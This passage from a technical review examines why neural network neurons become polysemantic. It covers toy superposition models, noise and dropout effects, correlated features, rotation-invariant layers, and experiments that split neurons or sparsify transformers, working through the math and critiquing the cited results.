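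They attribute the difference to the noise from training on small batches of examples, which large steps amplify. They argue that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this noise favors neurons that fire on few examples. Neurons with negative biases also fire rarely, so the same noise might have helped separate features in the toy networks.

The comparison is loose, however. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not measure polysemanticity, and a neuron that fires rarely can still respond to several unrelated features. Their batches contained 256 images, while the toy networks with 1,024 neurons used batches of 8,192 inputs, which average out much more of the noise. The classifiers also differed in quality. In one setting, test error was 60 per cent with small steps and 35 per cent with large ones.

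Training can also stop at an arrangement that is clearly worse than the best one. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues studied the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* with six features, two dimensions and one active feature per input. They proved that several regular polygons of feature directions are critical points, where the gradient is zero and training can stall. A pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon has a loss of 0.048, which is 30 per cent lower. Some networks moved from a square to a pentagon during training, but none moved from a pentagon to a hexagon.

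The researchers compared this with Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights after seeing $N$ examples. The region around a critical point receives more probability if its free energy,

$$F \approx N L + \lambda \log N + c,$$

is lower. Here $L$ is the loss, $c$ is roughly constant, and $\lambda$ measures complexity, or roughly how many weights must have precise values. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. With few examples the simpler pentagon is more probable, and with many examples the hexagon's lower loss outweighs its complexity. The formula puts the switch at about 600 examples, and the researchers' simulations found it between 600 and 700. Yet the networks they trained by gradient descent on 1,000 examples still did not move from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that distance or a barrier of high loss between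 two arrangements can prevent such a step, or that the step is possible but rare.

Neubauer and Assis later trained 200 networks at each of ten sparsity levels, starting each network from a noisy square arrangement. In their data, an active feature always has strength 1, so a hexagon with directions of length $\sqrt2$ and biases of −1 reconstructs every single-feature input exactly. The networks seldom reached a hexagon, even at the highest sparsities, where it was the best solution. In a few extra runs, networks trained with steps ten times as large reached it more often. Much of the excess loss came from features that started with small weights and large negative biases and never recovered. The toy networks with negative starting biases avoided this problem only because weight decay pulled their biases back toward zero.

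When this autoencoder fails to reach the best solution, it ends up with less sharing, because the best solution, the hexagon, fits more features into the same two dimensions. In the absolute-value task, failing to reach the best solution left more sharing. The path of training can therefore make a network either more or less polysemantic than the optimum.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that polysemantic arrangements with a higher loss also exist in sparse autoencoders and related methods. It constructs weights for which one unit responds to several features and the gradient is zero. The loss is above zero because the unit writes in a single direction, while reconstructing the features requires different ones. The construction does not show how often training stops at such a point.

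### From toy networks to language models

There is some indirect evidence that biases play a similar role in language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared copies of GPT-2 that started from different random weights. In one medium-sized copy, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had close counterparts in the other copies. These neurons usually had clear meanings, large negative biases and rare but strong activations, as expected of monosemantic neurons. But this is only a correlation. A neuron that has learned one rare feature needs to stay inactive on most inputs, so the negative bias could be a result of its specialization. Changing the starting biases of a language model would test whether biases also cause neurons to specialize.

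Jermyn and Schiefer were later among the researchers at the AI company Anthropic who concluded that this kind of approach could not make language models fully monosemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), they report training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several features.

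In their example, four equally likely features never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word with certainty when the neuron is on and guesses among the other three words when it is off. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words. Language models are trained with cross-entropy loss, which penalizes low probabilities for the correct word. This loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$ for the monosemantic neuron and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for the polysemantic one.

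With squared error, the loss would be 1/2 in both cases. More generally, if a model sorts $n$ such features into $g$ groups and cannot tell the members of a group apart, its lowest squared error is $(n-g)/n$ whatever the group sizes, so the loss is the same whether or not some features have their own neuron. Cross-entropy is lowest when the groups are equal in size, so no feature has its own neuron if there are at least twice as many features as groups. Jermyn and colleagues also used squared error in their toy networks, so Bricken and colleagues do not expect such equal-loss solutions in language models.

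The example still depends on a shortage of neurons. With a neuron for each of the four features, the model could predict every word with certainty and reach zero loss without any sharing. Cross-entropy therefore increases the benefit of sharing when neurons are scarce, but the argument does not rule out a monosemantic solution of equal loss in a layer with enough neurons for all its features.

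## Noise, correlated features and rotated axes

Even when a layer has a neuron for every feature, a single neuron can come to represent several features because of noise during training, because features are correlated, or because nothing aligns the features with the neuron axes. Some of this sharing lowers the training objective, and some has no effect on it.

### Noise inside the hidden layer

In the collision model, an L1 penalty drove each feature onto a single neuron, and two features that landed on the same neuron with opposite signs stayed there. Lecomte and colleagues name noise in the neurons as a second cause of incidental polysemanticity. This noise can have the same effect as the penalty if its excess kurtosis is negative, for example when it randomly shifts each activation up or down by a fixed amount.

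To see why the shape of the noise matters, add independent noise $\xi_k$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ to each hidden neuron. If the direction of feature $i$ has length 1, reading that feature picks up the noise

$$z = \sum_k W_{ik}\,\xi_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[z^2] = \sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[z^4] = \sigma^4\Big(3 + \gamma\sum_k W_{ik}^4\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the excess kurtosis of the noise in one neuron. The sum of fourth powers is 1 if the feature sits on one neuron and $1/r$ if it is spread evenly over $r$ neurons. Noise of $\pm\sigma$ has $\gamma = -2$, so the fourth moment is $\sigma^4$ for one neuron, $2\sigma^4$ for two and nearly $3\sigma^4$ for many. Spreading the feature leaves the variance of the noise unchanged but makes extreme values more common.

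A linear readout trained on squared error gains nothing from concentrating the feature, because its error depends only on the variance. With a ReLU readout, the shape can matter. Suppose that feature $i$ is absent and that a negative bias, or a negative overlap with the active feature, holds its output below the ReLU's threshold. Noise then causes an error only when it is large enough to cross the threshold. If the output is $\sigma/2$ below it, the expected squared errors, in units of $\sigma^2$, are:

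| Noise in each neuron | Excess kurtosis | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over many neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pm\sigma$ | −2 | 0.125 | 0.210 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 0.180 | 0.210 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Two-sided exponential | 3 | 0.247 | 0.210 |

The last column is constant because a sum of many small independent noise terms is nearly Gaussian, whatever the shape of their individual distributions. Noise with negative excess kurtosis therefore favors putting a feature on one neuron, while heavy-tailed noise favors spreading it across many. A positive overlap reverses this ranking, but training tends to remove positive overlaps.

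The fourth-moment term also makes a feature's weights compete. Its gradient with respect to a weight is proportional to the cube of that weight, so large weights grow proportionally faster than small ones. The neuron where a feature starts out strongest therefore has an advantage, as it did under the L1 penalty, and two features can again start out strongest on the same neuron. But the gradient is small at first. With random initial weights on 1,000 neurons, the sum of fourth powers is only about 0.003. The fourth moment is also only a rough guide to the error. Under $\pm\sigma$ noise, a feature split evenly between two neurons has an error of 0.209, so almost all of the reduction in error comes from the final step from two neurons to one.

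Noise can also make a collision better than two separate neurons. Suppose two features have separate neurons, with no output biases and $\pm\sigma$ noise smaller than 1. When one feature is active, the other's output receives only noise, and the ReLU passes half of its variance, for an error of $\sigma^2/2$. If the features instead share a neuron with weights 1 and −1, the inactive output receives about −1, and the noise is too small to raise it above zero. The objective therefore favours the collision in this comparison. But a negative bias of about $\sigma$ on each output removes nearly all of the advantage, because it suppresses the noise without sharing, and slightly longer feature directions make up for the weaker signal. The collision is therefore incidental in a network with output biases.

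### Noise on the input

Gaussian noise on the input can instead make neurons specialize. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained ReLU autoencoders to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. The neurons became specialized and fired on few images, even without an activity penalty.

Their explanation starts with what a ReLU does to noise. If a neuron's weights are $w$, input noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ reaches it with standard deviation $s = |w|\sigma$. When the neuron's noiseless input is exactly at the threshold, the ReLU cuts off the negative half of the noise and the average output rises by $0.4s$. When it is two standard deviations above or below the threshold, the rise is less than $0.01s$. But a neuron far above the threshold still passes on the random variation, while one far below it passes on almost nothing. The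 network's error is therefore lower if each neuron is normally well below the threshold and rises well above it on the few inputs where it is useful. Larger weights don't help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal.

Another term in the error penalizes similar input weights. Two neurons with similar weights receive similar noise, so their errors add up when both are on. Neurons that respond to different parts of the data avoid this.

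In a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, Bricken and colleagues found that more input noise led to fewer active neurons per image, and no neuron died. The biases became negative, as they did in the monosemantic neurons of Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks. Many neurons trained on raw pixels learned to detect edges at particular positions and angles, much like cells in the visual cortex. When the researchers removed the noise after an initial period of training, the activity stayed sparse, and final performance fell only at the highest noise levels. Sparse and dense networks could therefore do the original task about equally well, and the noisy phase determined which kind training produced.

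Bricken and colleagues suggest that noisy training might remove polysemanticity, though sparse activity alone does not guarantee this. A silent ReLU neuron blocks noise that arrives through its input weights, but hidden noise, which is added to the neuron's output, gets through even when the neuron is silent. Whether noise separates or mixes features therefore depends partly on where it enters the network.

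### Dropout and redundant codes

Dropout also acts inside the network, but it penalizes features that depend on one neuron. Suppose it removes each neuron with probability $D$ and scales up the remaining activations to keep the average unchanged. If the collision model stores feature $i$ with length 1, the variance of its output when it is active is

$$\frac{D}{1-D}\sum_k W_{ik}^4.$$

This is the same sum of fourth powers as before, but now a larger sum always increases the error. Spreading a feature evenly over ten neurons cuts the variance to a tenth.

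If neurons are plentiful, a network can spread each feature across several neurons without sharing them. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, each feature can have four neurons of its own, which gives a variance of $\tfrac14 D/(1-D)$. The network can do better if each pair of features shares eight neurons, with the two features represented by opposite signs. If only one feature is active at a time, the output ReLU removes the interference between partners and the variance falls to $\tfrac18 D/(1-D)$. At 50 per cent dropout, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The objective favours this sharing because of dropout, without which separate groups would do equally well.

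Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, make a more general argument from information theory. If a layer can transmit $C$ bits without noise, a code with no redundancy loses a fraction $D$ of the remaining information at every dropout layer, so about $C(1-D)^N$ is left after $N$ layers. A redundant code can repair the damage at each layer and keep about $C(1-D)$. With 10 per cent dropout and ten layers, the redundant code keeps about 90 per cent of the capacity instead of 35 per cent. They conclude that moderate noise should spread the representation of each input over several neurons, which discourages monosemantic codes.

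Redundancy by itself does not imply mixing, since a network can keep several dedicated copies of each feature. Mixing becomes useful because it needs fewer neurons for the same protection. Suppose four features must survive the loss of any two neurons. Dedicated copies require three neurons per feature, or 12 in all. Six are enough if four neurons carry one feature each and the other two carry the sums

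$$f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_1 + 2f_2 + 3f_3 + 4f_4.$$

If any two of the six neurons are lost, the other four still determine all four features, provided that later layers can tell which neurons are missing. Without mixing, even eight neurons, twice the number of features, can't guarantee this protection. A noisy network can therefore use more neurons than its number of features suggests.

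Marshall and Kirchner's experiments support the claim about redundancy better than the claim about mixing. A trained autoencoder with dropout did not show the exponential loss of information expected from a code without redundancy. In image networks, they measured how the variance of the activations was distributed over independent directions. Higher dropout generally concentrated the variance in fewer directions, and in later layers the variance fell off in a step-like way, which they interpret as a sign of error correction. But dedicated copies would produce the same pattern. In the four-feature example, the activations vary along only four directions whether the layer has 12 monosemantic neurons or six neurons, two of them mixed. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing the features and counting how many each neuron responds to.

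### Correlated features that reconstruct each other

The codes so far treat interference as an error to suppress. When features are correlated, interference can instead carry useful information. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, studies this with ReLU autoencoders that use the same weights to encode and decode. Before the ReLU, the reconstruction of feature $i$ is

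$$|w_i|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)f_j + b_i.$$

If other features tend to be active when feature $i$ is, the sum can supply part of the signal.

In an idealized case, 12 features follow a yearly cycle, and feature $j$ has strength $\cos(\theta - 30^\circ j)$, where $\theta$ is the time of year expressed as an angle. Two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, determine all 12 strengths. The network can represent the features as vectors spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, each with squared length $1/6$, and reconstruct every strength exactly. Each feature supplies one sixth of its own reconstruction, and the other 11 supply the rest.

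This code needs only two dimensions, but it can also be the best one in a wider layer. With 12 dimensions, the network could give every feature a perpendicular direction of length 1, for a total squared weight of 12, compared with 2 for the circular code. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, so it makes the circular code better however wide the layer is. Without weight decay, the two codes have equal loss and the overlap is incidental.

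Less extreme correlations also produce overlap. In a linear autoencoder with tied weights and a weight-decay penalty of $\lambda$ times the total squared weight, the best code keeps each independent direction of variation in the data with strength $1 - \lambda/(2s)$, where $s$ is the variance along it. It drops directions with $s$ below $\lambda/2$. For two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the common part has variance 1.9 and the difference has variance 0.1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the network keeps the common part at a strength of 0.97 but the difference at only 0.5. The two feature directions are then 71 degrees apart instead of 90, even if the layer has unused dimensions. At this $\lambda$, once the correlation exceeds 0.95, the network drops the difference and the features share one direction.

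In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the networks stored correlated features at right angles when there was room. As space ran out, they placed these features close together, and finally kept only their common part. Anticorrelated features tended to overlap negatively. The statistics of the data therefore influence which features share space, and the same groupings may recur across random starts.

Prieto and colleagues tested autoencoders on synthetic features with cyclic correlations and on real text. For 12 synthetic features, ReLU networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions mostly stored them in opposite pairs, and networks with 12 dimensions gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

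For the text experiments, the researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia and trained autoencoders to compress these lists. At 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, seasonal words such as "Christmas" lay near the months they occur with, and a linear readout recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

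They also showed that the overlap helps reconstruction. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, the $R^2$ for "Beatles" was above 0.5, because related words such as the band members' surnames contributed. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the validation passages that contained "Beatles". A negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false positives when similar words appeared without "Beatles".

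800 or 1,000 dimensions are far too few for 10,000 words, so these results do not show overlap in a layer with enough dimensions to give each feature its own. The synthetic networks with 12 dimensions show no overlap, but Prieto and colleagues did not test weight decay at that width, so the case for overlap there rests on the calculation above. Calling a neuron polysemantic because it responds to "December" and "Christmas" would also stretch the requirement that its features be unrelated, since the neuron may simply represent the season.

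### When efficient codes separate features

These autoencoders have linear hidden layers, so the results concern overlapping directions and not individual neurons. A theory from neuroscience that does address individual neurons assumes that activations can't be negative, that activity uses energy, and that a linear readout must recover every variable. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* derives conditions under which the most energy-efficient such code gives each variable its own neurons. The main requirement is that the variables jointly cover enough of their range, which they can do without being independent.

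The reason is again the bias that keeps each neuron non-negative. Let $x$ and $y$ have mean zero and lowest values $-x_0$ and $-y_0$. A neuron that carries $ax + by$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, needs a bias $c$ large enough for the lowest value the sum ever takes. Its mean squared activity is lower than that of two separate neurons carrying $ax$ and $by$ if

$$c^2 + 2ab\,\mathrm{cov}(x,y) < a^2x_0^2 + b^2y_0^2.$$

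If $x$ and $y$ sometimes reach their lowest values together, $c$ must be $ax_0 + by_0$ and mixing can't reduce the cost. If they never do, a smaller bias may be enough.

For example, compare two data sets with two variables each. In one, the variables take the values $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ equally often. In the other, only one variable differs from zero at a time, so the values are $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. A separate code has neurons for $x$ and $y$, and a mixed code has neurons for $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$, each with the smallest bias that keeps it non-negative. The mean squared activity, added over both neurons, is:

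| Data | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Both variables always nonzero | 4 | 6 |
| One variable nonzero at a time | 3 | 2 |

Both codes use two neurons for two variables and allow exact recovery. The variables are uncorrelated in both data sets, so correlation can't explain the difference. In the second data set, the objective favours the mixed code because $x$ and $y$ are never at their lowest values together, which allows a smaller bias.

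For features that are either absent (0) or present (1), the same theory usually favors separate neurons. The lowest value is 0, and two unrelated features, such as "is written in French" and "mentions a dog", are often absent together. A neuron that carries $ax + by$ needs no bias, but its mean squared activity exceeds that of two separate neurons by $2ab$ times the probability that both features are present. Mixing is therefore never better than separation, and matches it only if the features never occur together. The theory gives more reason to expect mixing among quantities that vary above and below an average. It also depends on a penalty on activity, whereas language models are usually trained with a penalty on weights or none at all.

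### Layers without special axes

The main example in language models of a layer without a privileged basis is the residual stream, a running list of activations that each block of a transformer reads from and adds to. Blocks read it through weight matrices and write to it through others. For any rotation $Q$, one can replace the stream $h$ by $Qh$, each writing matrix $A$ by $QA$ and each reading matrix $B$ by $BQ^\top$. Every block then receives the same input as before, because

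$$BQ^\top Qh = Bh.$$

Some versions of layer normalization subtract the average activation, which singles out the direction in which all activations are equal, but the remaining directions can still rotate freely. Layer normalization may also scale each activation separately, but the next weight matrix can absorb that scaling.

Widening such a layer does not align its features with its neurons. If ten perpendicular features have a random orientation in 1,000 dimensions, each neuron responds to all ten, with typical weights of about 0.03. In a million dimensions, the typical weight falls to 0.001, but each neuron still responds to all ten, and its strongest feature accounts for only about a quarter of its total absolute weight. This sharing is incidental, but unlike chance collisions, it does not become rarer as neurons are added.

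*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemanticity to the freedom to change the basis, and notes that functions such as GELU only partly concentrate meaning in single neurons. This may be because GELU is almost linear for small inputs, so it does little there to distinguish the neuron axes from other directions. For example, it roughly halves both 0.1 and −0.1, to 0.054 and −0.046. Over larger inputs it is clearly nonlinear, because it passes large positive values nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

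Rotation can't fully explain the paper's own examples of polysemantic neurons, which come from the penultimate layer of the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron there responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The layer averages the outputs of a ReLU, so its axes are already special rather than an arbitrary choice of basis. A shortage of neurons or the course of training may have contributed.

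The optimizer can make some axes special even when the architecture does not. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, so rotating the whole problem rotates every step with it. If the random initial weights have no preferred direction and the only penalty is on squared weights, nothing in training favors aligning features with one set of axes over another. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about the same amount. A gradient of $(0.9, 0.1)$ produces a step along $(1, 1)$, but if the axes are rotated so that one lines up with the gradient, the step is exactly along the gradient.

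Adam's path therefore depends on the axes, so they can differ from other directions even in the residual stream of a network trained with it. But each axis can still represent several features when an optimizer distinguishes the axes in this way.

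## Widening, splitting and sparsifying networks as a test

Removing necessary sharing takes more neurons or raises the loss, so researchers can test whether sharing is necessary by trying to remove it. If a trained network without sharing reaches the original loss at the same width, the sharing was unnecessary. If its loss is higher, the sharing may have been necessary, but training may also have missed a better solution, or the method of suppressing sharing may have harmed the network in another way.

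The effects of widening a network are harder to interpret, because the necessary and incidental explanations both predict less sharing and a lower loss. A wider layer relieves a shortage of neurons, but it also makes features less likely to share a neuron by chance and is often easier to train. Jermyn and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the initialization or the learning rate, but most of the experiments below also change the number of neurons, the connections or the activation function.

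### Splitting neurons without adding weights

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, by Linghao Kong, Inimai Subramanian and colleagues, varies the number of neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. In its main example, a network receives 32 on/off inputs in eight groups of four and must detect whether all four inputs in at least one group are on. Each group, called a clause, counts as one feature. The network has eight hidden ReLU neurons, each connected to all 32 inputs.

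After some initial training, the researchers replaced each neuron with two. They divided the old neuron's incoming weights equally between the new ones and gave each a copy of its bias and outgoing weight. The copies added eight outgoing weights, so the researchers deleted the eight smallest weights in the network. They then continued training. The split changes what the network computes, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, with a bias in each term.

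The original network, trained for just as long, reached 78.7 per cent accuracy on test data, where guessing would give 50. Splitting it at random gave 88.7 per cent. Keeping the four inputs of each clause together in the split gave 99.4 per cent, but this also gave the network information about which inputs belong together. With eight neurons, the relative gain from splitting grew with the number of clauses up to about 16, then levelled off. With eight clauses, the gain shrank as the number of neurons increased.

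Kong and colleagues conclude that the original network had too few neurons, so its features interfered, and that splitting reduced the interference. They support this with a calculation for random connections, in which a neuron "covers" a clause if it is connected to all four of the clause's inputs. Doubling the neurons while keeping the number of weights fixed cuts the expected number of neurons that cover both clauses in a given pair by a factor of about $2^7$, or 128. But the calculation counts every clause a neuron is connected to, whether or not the neuron responds to it. A neuron in the original network that gave zero weight to 28 of its inputs would respond to one clause and still count as covering all eight.

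The same calculation does not explain the result of the random split well. When a neuron is split, the four inputs of a given clause have only about a 10 per cent chance of all landing in the same half. With eight neurons, there is a 43 per cent chance that no new neuron receives all four. On average, therefore, more than three of the eight clauses could not have a neuron of their own that detects them, yet accuracy rose by ten points. By the researchers' formula, about 41 original neurons would be needed for a 95 per cent chance of covering every clause.

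### Eight neurons were enough for eight clauses

The original network could have solved the task without any sharing. In the training data, an input that is on has a value between 3 and 3.5, and one that is off has a value between 0 and 0.5. If a neuron has weight 1 on the four inputs of its clause and weight 0 on the others, its weighted sum is at least 12 when the clause is complete. With one input missing, the sum is at most $3 \times 3.5 + 0.5 = 11$. A bias of −11 therefore gives

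$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 11),$$

which is at least 1 for a complete clause and 0 otherwise. (A bias of −3 would work for inputs of exactly 0 and 1, but here the neuron would fire whenever a single input had a value above 3.) Eight such neurons cover the eight clauses. An output layer like the one in the separated solution to Adler and colleagues' task, with a bias in place of the constant neuron, then gives 100 per cent accuracy. This solution uses 40 of the network's 264 weights.

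The separated solution has a lower loss than the trained network even when the small weight penalties used in training are included. With suitable scaling, its total loss is below 0.03. The trained network misclassified 21.3 per cent of test examples, and each error adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the cross-entropy, so its average test loss was at least about 0.15. Any sharing in the trained network was therefore incidental by definition. The network was wide enough for the separated solution, but training did not find it. More training of the same kind would probably not have helped, since the researchers trained this example for 1,000 epochs instead of the usual 25 before and 25 after the split.

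The weights suggest what went wrong in the original network, where Kong and colleagues found clear patterns for only four of the eight clauses. A network that detected four of the eight clauses and gave no false alarms would correctly classify half of the positive examples and all of the negative ones. Its accuracy would be 75 per cent, close to the 78.7 per cent they measured. In separate runs with eight clauses, total feature capacity averaged 3.9, while the separated solution has a capacity of 8, the most that eight neurons allow. One would expect a network limited by a shortage of neurons to use more of its capacity.

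Extra neurons can help with this kind of failure even if eight are enough in principle. In a rough model, each neuron settles on one clause at random, much as neurons settle on random clusters in the theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues. Eight neurons would then cover 5.3 clauses on average, and would cover all eight in only about one run in 400. Sixteen neurons would cover 7.1 on average. The benefit of splitting would also shrink as neurons were added, a pattern that Kong and colleagues attribute to a shortage.

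Their other experiments show similar failures. When they added a trainable linear layer before the eight-clause network, the unsplit network reached 80.2 per cent accuracy with eight neurons and only 91.6 per cent with 32, or four per clause. Splitting the 32 neurons still raised accuracy to about 94.5 per cent. An unsplit image classifier with 100 classes and 512 inputs to a final hidden layer of eight neurons stayed at chance, 1 per cent. Splitting it by groups of related inputs raised accuracy to 42.3 per cent. With 256 inputs and the same eight neurons, the unsplit network averaged 14.1 per cent, so having only eight neurons did not by itself keep accuracy at chance.

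A direct test would start an eight-neuron network near the separated solution and check whether training keeps it there. Another would take the split network that reached 99.4 per cent, merge its 16 neurons back into eight and retrain it.

### Splitting in image classifiers

A shortage of neurons is more plausible when a layer of four or eight must distinguish 100 kinds of object. Kong and colleagues trained such classifiers on image descriptions from CLIP, a pretrained vision model. Their method divides the old neuron's inputs among the new neurons, with no overlap. They compared it with a control that gave each new neuron the same number of inputs, chosen at random, so some inputs could be shared and others left out.

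| Neurons before splitting | Unsplit accuracy | Random inputs | Separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

In the wider networks, the control did slightly worse than no splitting, which supports Kong and colleagues' conclusion that separating the inputs matters, and not just adding neurons. But in the narrow networks, where splitting helped most, the control achieved nearly all of the gain. Splits based on an estimate of which inputs formed a feature did no better than random ones. These results show that more neurons help when a layer is very narrow, but they give little evidence about which features were sharing neurons or whether separating those features caused the improvement.

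### Splitting a unit without changing the network

Other methods divide a unit into parts while preserving the network's behavior. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this in pretrained vision models. It first finds the image regions that activate a unit most strongly. For each region, it computes the contribution of each unit in the previous layer by multiplying that unit's activation by the weight connecting the two units. A clustering algorithm then groups regions with similar contributions. If dogs and violins activate the unit through different units in the previous layer, they form two clusters.

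The method creates one subunit per cluster. An incoming weight that matters much more for one cluster goes to that subunit, and a weight with no clear winner is divided equally. For example, suppose a unit has weights 2 and 1 from two dog detectors, 2 from a violin detector and 1 from a detector of brown surfaces, with a bias of −0.8. The division is:

| | Dog detectors | Violin detector | Brown detector | Bias |
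|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Dog subunit | 2, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Violin subunit | 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

For a brown dog that activates both dog detectors and the brown detector at strength 1, the subunits give 3.0 and 0.2, and the original unit gives 3.2. The subunits' outputs always sum exactly to the original unit's output, because their weights and biases add up to the original ones. The network adds these outputs before applying any nonlinear function, so its own output doesn't change. In Kong and colleagues' network, each sub-neuron has its own ReLU, which is why that network needed further training.

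According to Bağcı and colleagues, earlier methods offered only part of this. PURE also clusters the contributions of earlier units, but it doesn't change the network, so it provides no separate subunits to manipulate. A method for convolutional networks creates real subunits but needs labelled images and leaves an uninterpretable remainder. Sparse autoencoders need no labels but reproduce the activations only approximately.

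Any division of the weights, even a random one, gives parts that sum exactly, so the exact sum is not evidence that the parts are meaningful. The evidence comes from the clusters and from the images that activate each subunit, which Bağcı and colleagues found to be more coherent than the images that activate the original units. The method still assumes that different concepts activate a unit through different earlier units. If dogs seen from the front and from the side activated different earlier units, the method could split a dog unit that had only one meaning.

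Coherent subunits show that the previous layer already separates the concepts. This resembles the car circuit in InceptionV1, where a clean car detector fed into neurons for dogs. Coherent subunits do not show that the polysemantic layer had room to keep the concepts apart, because the method adds units to that layer and later layers still receive only their sum. Splitting 1,000 units into three subunits each gives 3,000 subunits. These might represent 3,000 concepts, too many for the original layer to give each its own neuron, or 750 concepts that each appear in four subunits, which would fit. Counting the distinct concepts would be a first step towards telling these cases apart. One would then have to train a layer of the original width with one neuron per concept and compare its loss with the original's.

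### An activation function that discourages sharing

Researchers at Anthropic tried to reduce polysemanticity in language models by changing the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual GELU with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

where softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest inputs. If one of four neurons receives 4 and the others receive 0, the first keeps an activation of about 3.8. If all four receive 1, each keeps only 0.25. A feature therefore survives better on one neuron than spread over several.

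The change alone made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The researchers note that one would expect this if neurons were in short supply. They then restored performance by adding layer normalization after the new function. With it, people who did not know which kind of model a neuron came from could quickly find a clear explanation for 60 per cent of neurons, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

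Elhage and colleagues found evidence that some features had only become harder to see, so the same performance with clearer neurons does not by itself show that much of the original sharing was unnecessary. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number does not change the output of layer normalization, so normalization can enlarge a feature that is spread over many neurons after the activation function shrinks it. The researchers examined the neurons before normalization, where such features are faint. Normalization also cancels the denominator of the softmax, so the model behaves exactly as if each neuron computed $x e^x$ on its own.

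The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for incidental sharing than the rise from 35 to 60 per cent suggests. It is also imperfect evidence for necessary sharing, because the researchers had originally added normalization to fix possible problems with activation scale and optimization, and such problems may account for part of the initial loss of performance. Elhage and colleagues called their results moderate evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

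### Transformers with few nonzero weights

A later approach limits the connections instead of the activations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections is less able to combine many unrelated features.

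To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it when every other part was fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit's parts severely damaged performance on its task, so the model relied on them.

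For a given total number of weights, keeping fewer of them nonzero made the model more interpretable, with smaller circuits, but raised its loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave both smaller circuits and lower loss. This resembles the result of Kong and colleagues, and it fits the idea that extra width reduces the need for features to share neurons. However, widening also increases the number of positions the nonzero weights can occupy. With ten times as many positions, specifying where each nonzero weight goes takes about 3.3 more bits, so the wider model is more expressive even if sharing doesn't change.

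Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. That figure overstates the value of sharing, because current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights inefficiently and the training method left many neurons permanently inactive. A limit on connections can also harm a neuron that has only one meaning. A neuron for "mentions a dog" might need to read dozens of signals for different breeds and names, and would lose most of them. The 16-fold comparison matches the two models' loss but not their width, so it does not show that an ordinary model could have had such compact circuits at its own size.

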